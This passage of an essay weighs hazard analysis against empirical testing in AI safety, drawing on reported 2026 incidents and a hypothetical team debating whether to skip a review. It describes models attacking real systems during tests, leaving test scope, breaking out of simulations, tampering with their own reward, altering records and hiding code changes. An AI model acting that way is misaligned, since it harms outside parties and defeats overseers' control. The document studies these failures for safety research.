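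A review would have been less useful for predicting how the models behaved once they were online. In July Anthropic thought that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the simulation, and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. Anthropic then re-ran the models from various points in the transcripts, changing the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the surroundings were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. By September Anthropic had withdrawn its first explanation and instead blamed recklessness in pursuing a task and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify carrying on.

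The AISI case involved no false belief about the internet connection. A reviewer could have asked whether internet access was worth the risk, but to answer that, they would have needed some idea of how often the model would leave the scope of the test. It is hard to see how anyone could have worked out by thought alone that this would happen in 9 of 43 runs.

### Nguyen's three kinds of rigor

Nguyen distinguishes three kinds of rigor in AI. Conceptual rigor is the use of clear terms and explicit assumptions. Epistemic rigor produces reliable knowledge through results that other researchers can reproduce, predict and explain. Operational rigor makes systems work dependably through testing, monitoring and sound design. Aeronautical engineers test whether an aircraft behaves as a well-understood theory predicts, but Nguyen argues that AI researchers use testing as a substitute for understanding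 they lack.

He thinks progress towards general intelligence currently favours operational rigor. Researchers can define a measure of performance and improve the system against it, even without a theory of intelligence. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems serve the values of their designers or the good of humanity, depends more on conceptual and epistemic rigor. One reason is that people have to decide which behaviours to rule out, which is a conceptual question. They also have to know whether a model will keep its intended objectives in conditions unlike its training, and a good test score does not show this.

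The 2026 incidents fit this argument fairly well. Anthropic had tested its models extensively, but never on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope. It has since added such a test, and says that other gaps probably remain. A single test can show that a model is able to do something, but showing that it will never do it would take a test for every situation in which it might.

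Testing has nevertheless improved alignment without much understanding. In a simulated re-creation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, would do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic found that additional alignment training reduced the biased reasoning, though it could not find a single root cause. It is cautious about these figures because the newer models did harm only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Nguyen's claim is strongest for highly capable agents, so this progress with today's models does not refute it, but it does weaken any suggestion that alignment has to wait for a theory.

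### Why laboratories want contact with real models

The AI companies offer their own defense of empirical safety work. Anthropic says it tests models for safety before release because nobody yet knows what they can do. On its Alignment Science blog, it also presents case studies of misbehaving agents as "concrete anchor points" for threats that would otherwise stay abstract. Once researchers have seen an agent alter records or hide a code change, they can measure similar failures and build safeguards against them. OpenAI's commitment to learning from deployment rests on a similar idea, as does the decision by Neel Nanda's team to test interpretability methods on measurable tasks.

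Anthropic researchers suspected that rewarding a model for cheating during training makes it more willing to do harm elsewhere, which would have been hard to establish by analysis alone. They deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training tasks that models had cheated on or that reviewers had found easy to cheat on. They then tested it in simulated scenarios, where a second language model invented the result of every action so that nothing could reach a real system. The model broke out of its simulated environment, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training did not behave as badly, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

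The experiment supports the suspicion, but it doesn't give a precise estimate of how much cheating contributed to the July incidents, because the researchers used only faulty tasks, which are a minority in ordinary training. It also met all three conditions, since the researchers were watching for the failure, they could discard the model, and the simulation kept it contained.

People who favour experiment can add that hazard analysis on paper also has a poor record. Anthropic's written risk analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, noted that the model was sometimes willing to take misaligned actions to complete tasks, which is close to what went wrong in the tests. One model had already attacked a real target in January, and nobody connected the danger with the exercises. Anthropic's explanation in July also came from analysis, and experiments overturned it. People who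 reviewed training tasks sometimes dismissed automatic warnings as false alarms, so faulty tasks stayed in use.

These failures don't show how often hazard analysis fails, because a list of incidents leaves out the faults that reviews caught. The failures also differ in kind. Predicting what a new model will want or believe is very difficult, but reviewers can get a useful answer without predicting the model's behaviour if they ask which assumption keeps a test safe and what would follow if it were false.

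Some of the disagreement is about how realistic tests should be. A sealed simulation protects outsiders, but a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently. Live internet access makes a test more realistic and more dangerous. Anthropic calls for a wider discussion of how to balance realism and safety. More testing or analysis does not remove this trade-off, but researchers can use what they learn in sealed tests to decide whether a riskier test is justified. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024), which describes Google DeepMind's approach, treats research on foreseeing risks as a guide to evaluation.

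### A hypothetical team that skips its review

Imagine a team about to train a model on several thousand new tasks. An outside supplier built many of the tasks, and some let the model run code. The company requires a two-day hazard review, in which someone lists what the model could reach, what each group of tasks rewards and who could stop the run. One engineer objects that the bitter lesson is that human analysis loses to computation, so the team should start the run and fix whatever goes wrong.

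Her argument depends on the bitter lesson applying to how people work, but Sutton's essay is about what they build into an agent. The review would not change the model, the learning method or the amount of computation. Her argument also depends on hazard analysis failing as chess knowledge did, but none of Sutton's four cases includes a hazard analysis. Finally, his claim is about the long term. Chess researchers could back the wrong approach for decades and then switch, but this team has to avoid serious harm on this run.

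She could make a better argument from the bitter lesson by proposing that AI agents do the review. Agents can probe the environment for ways out and read all the tasks, which two people could not do in two days. Sutton's history would give the team some reason to expect agents to do this better than human reviewers. But the team would still be doing a hazard analysis before the run.

Her last argument is that the review takes more time than it saves. Suppose that the setup has a 10% chance of a serious fault, and that the review would find half of such faults. The review then prevents a failure 5% of the time. If a failure means discarding three days of training, the review saves 0.15 days on average and takes two, so she is right to skip it. The review is worth doing only if a failure would do harm equivalent to losing more than 40 days of work. A model that enters a stranger's systems could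 easily do that much harm. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, in addition to any losses at the affected organisations.

So her argument assumes that the team would notice any failure in this run, could undo it, and would be the only people harmed. Sutton's researchers could take this for granted because they were building systems to play chess and transcribe speech. Her team can't check the assumption without the review she wants to skip, which would list what the model can access, who is monitoring it and how to reverse its actions.
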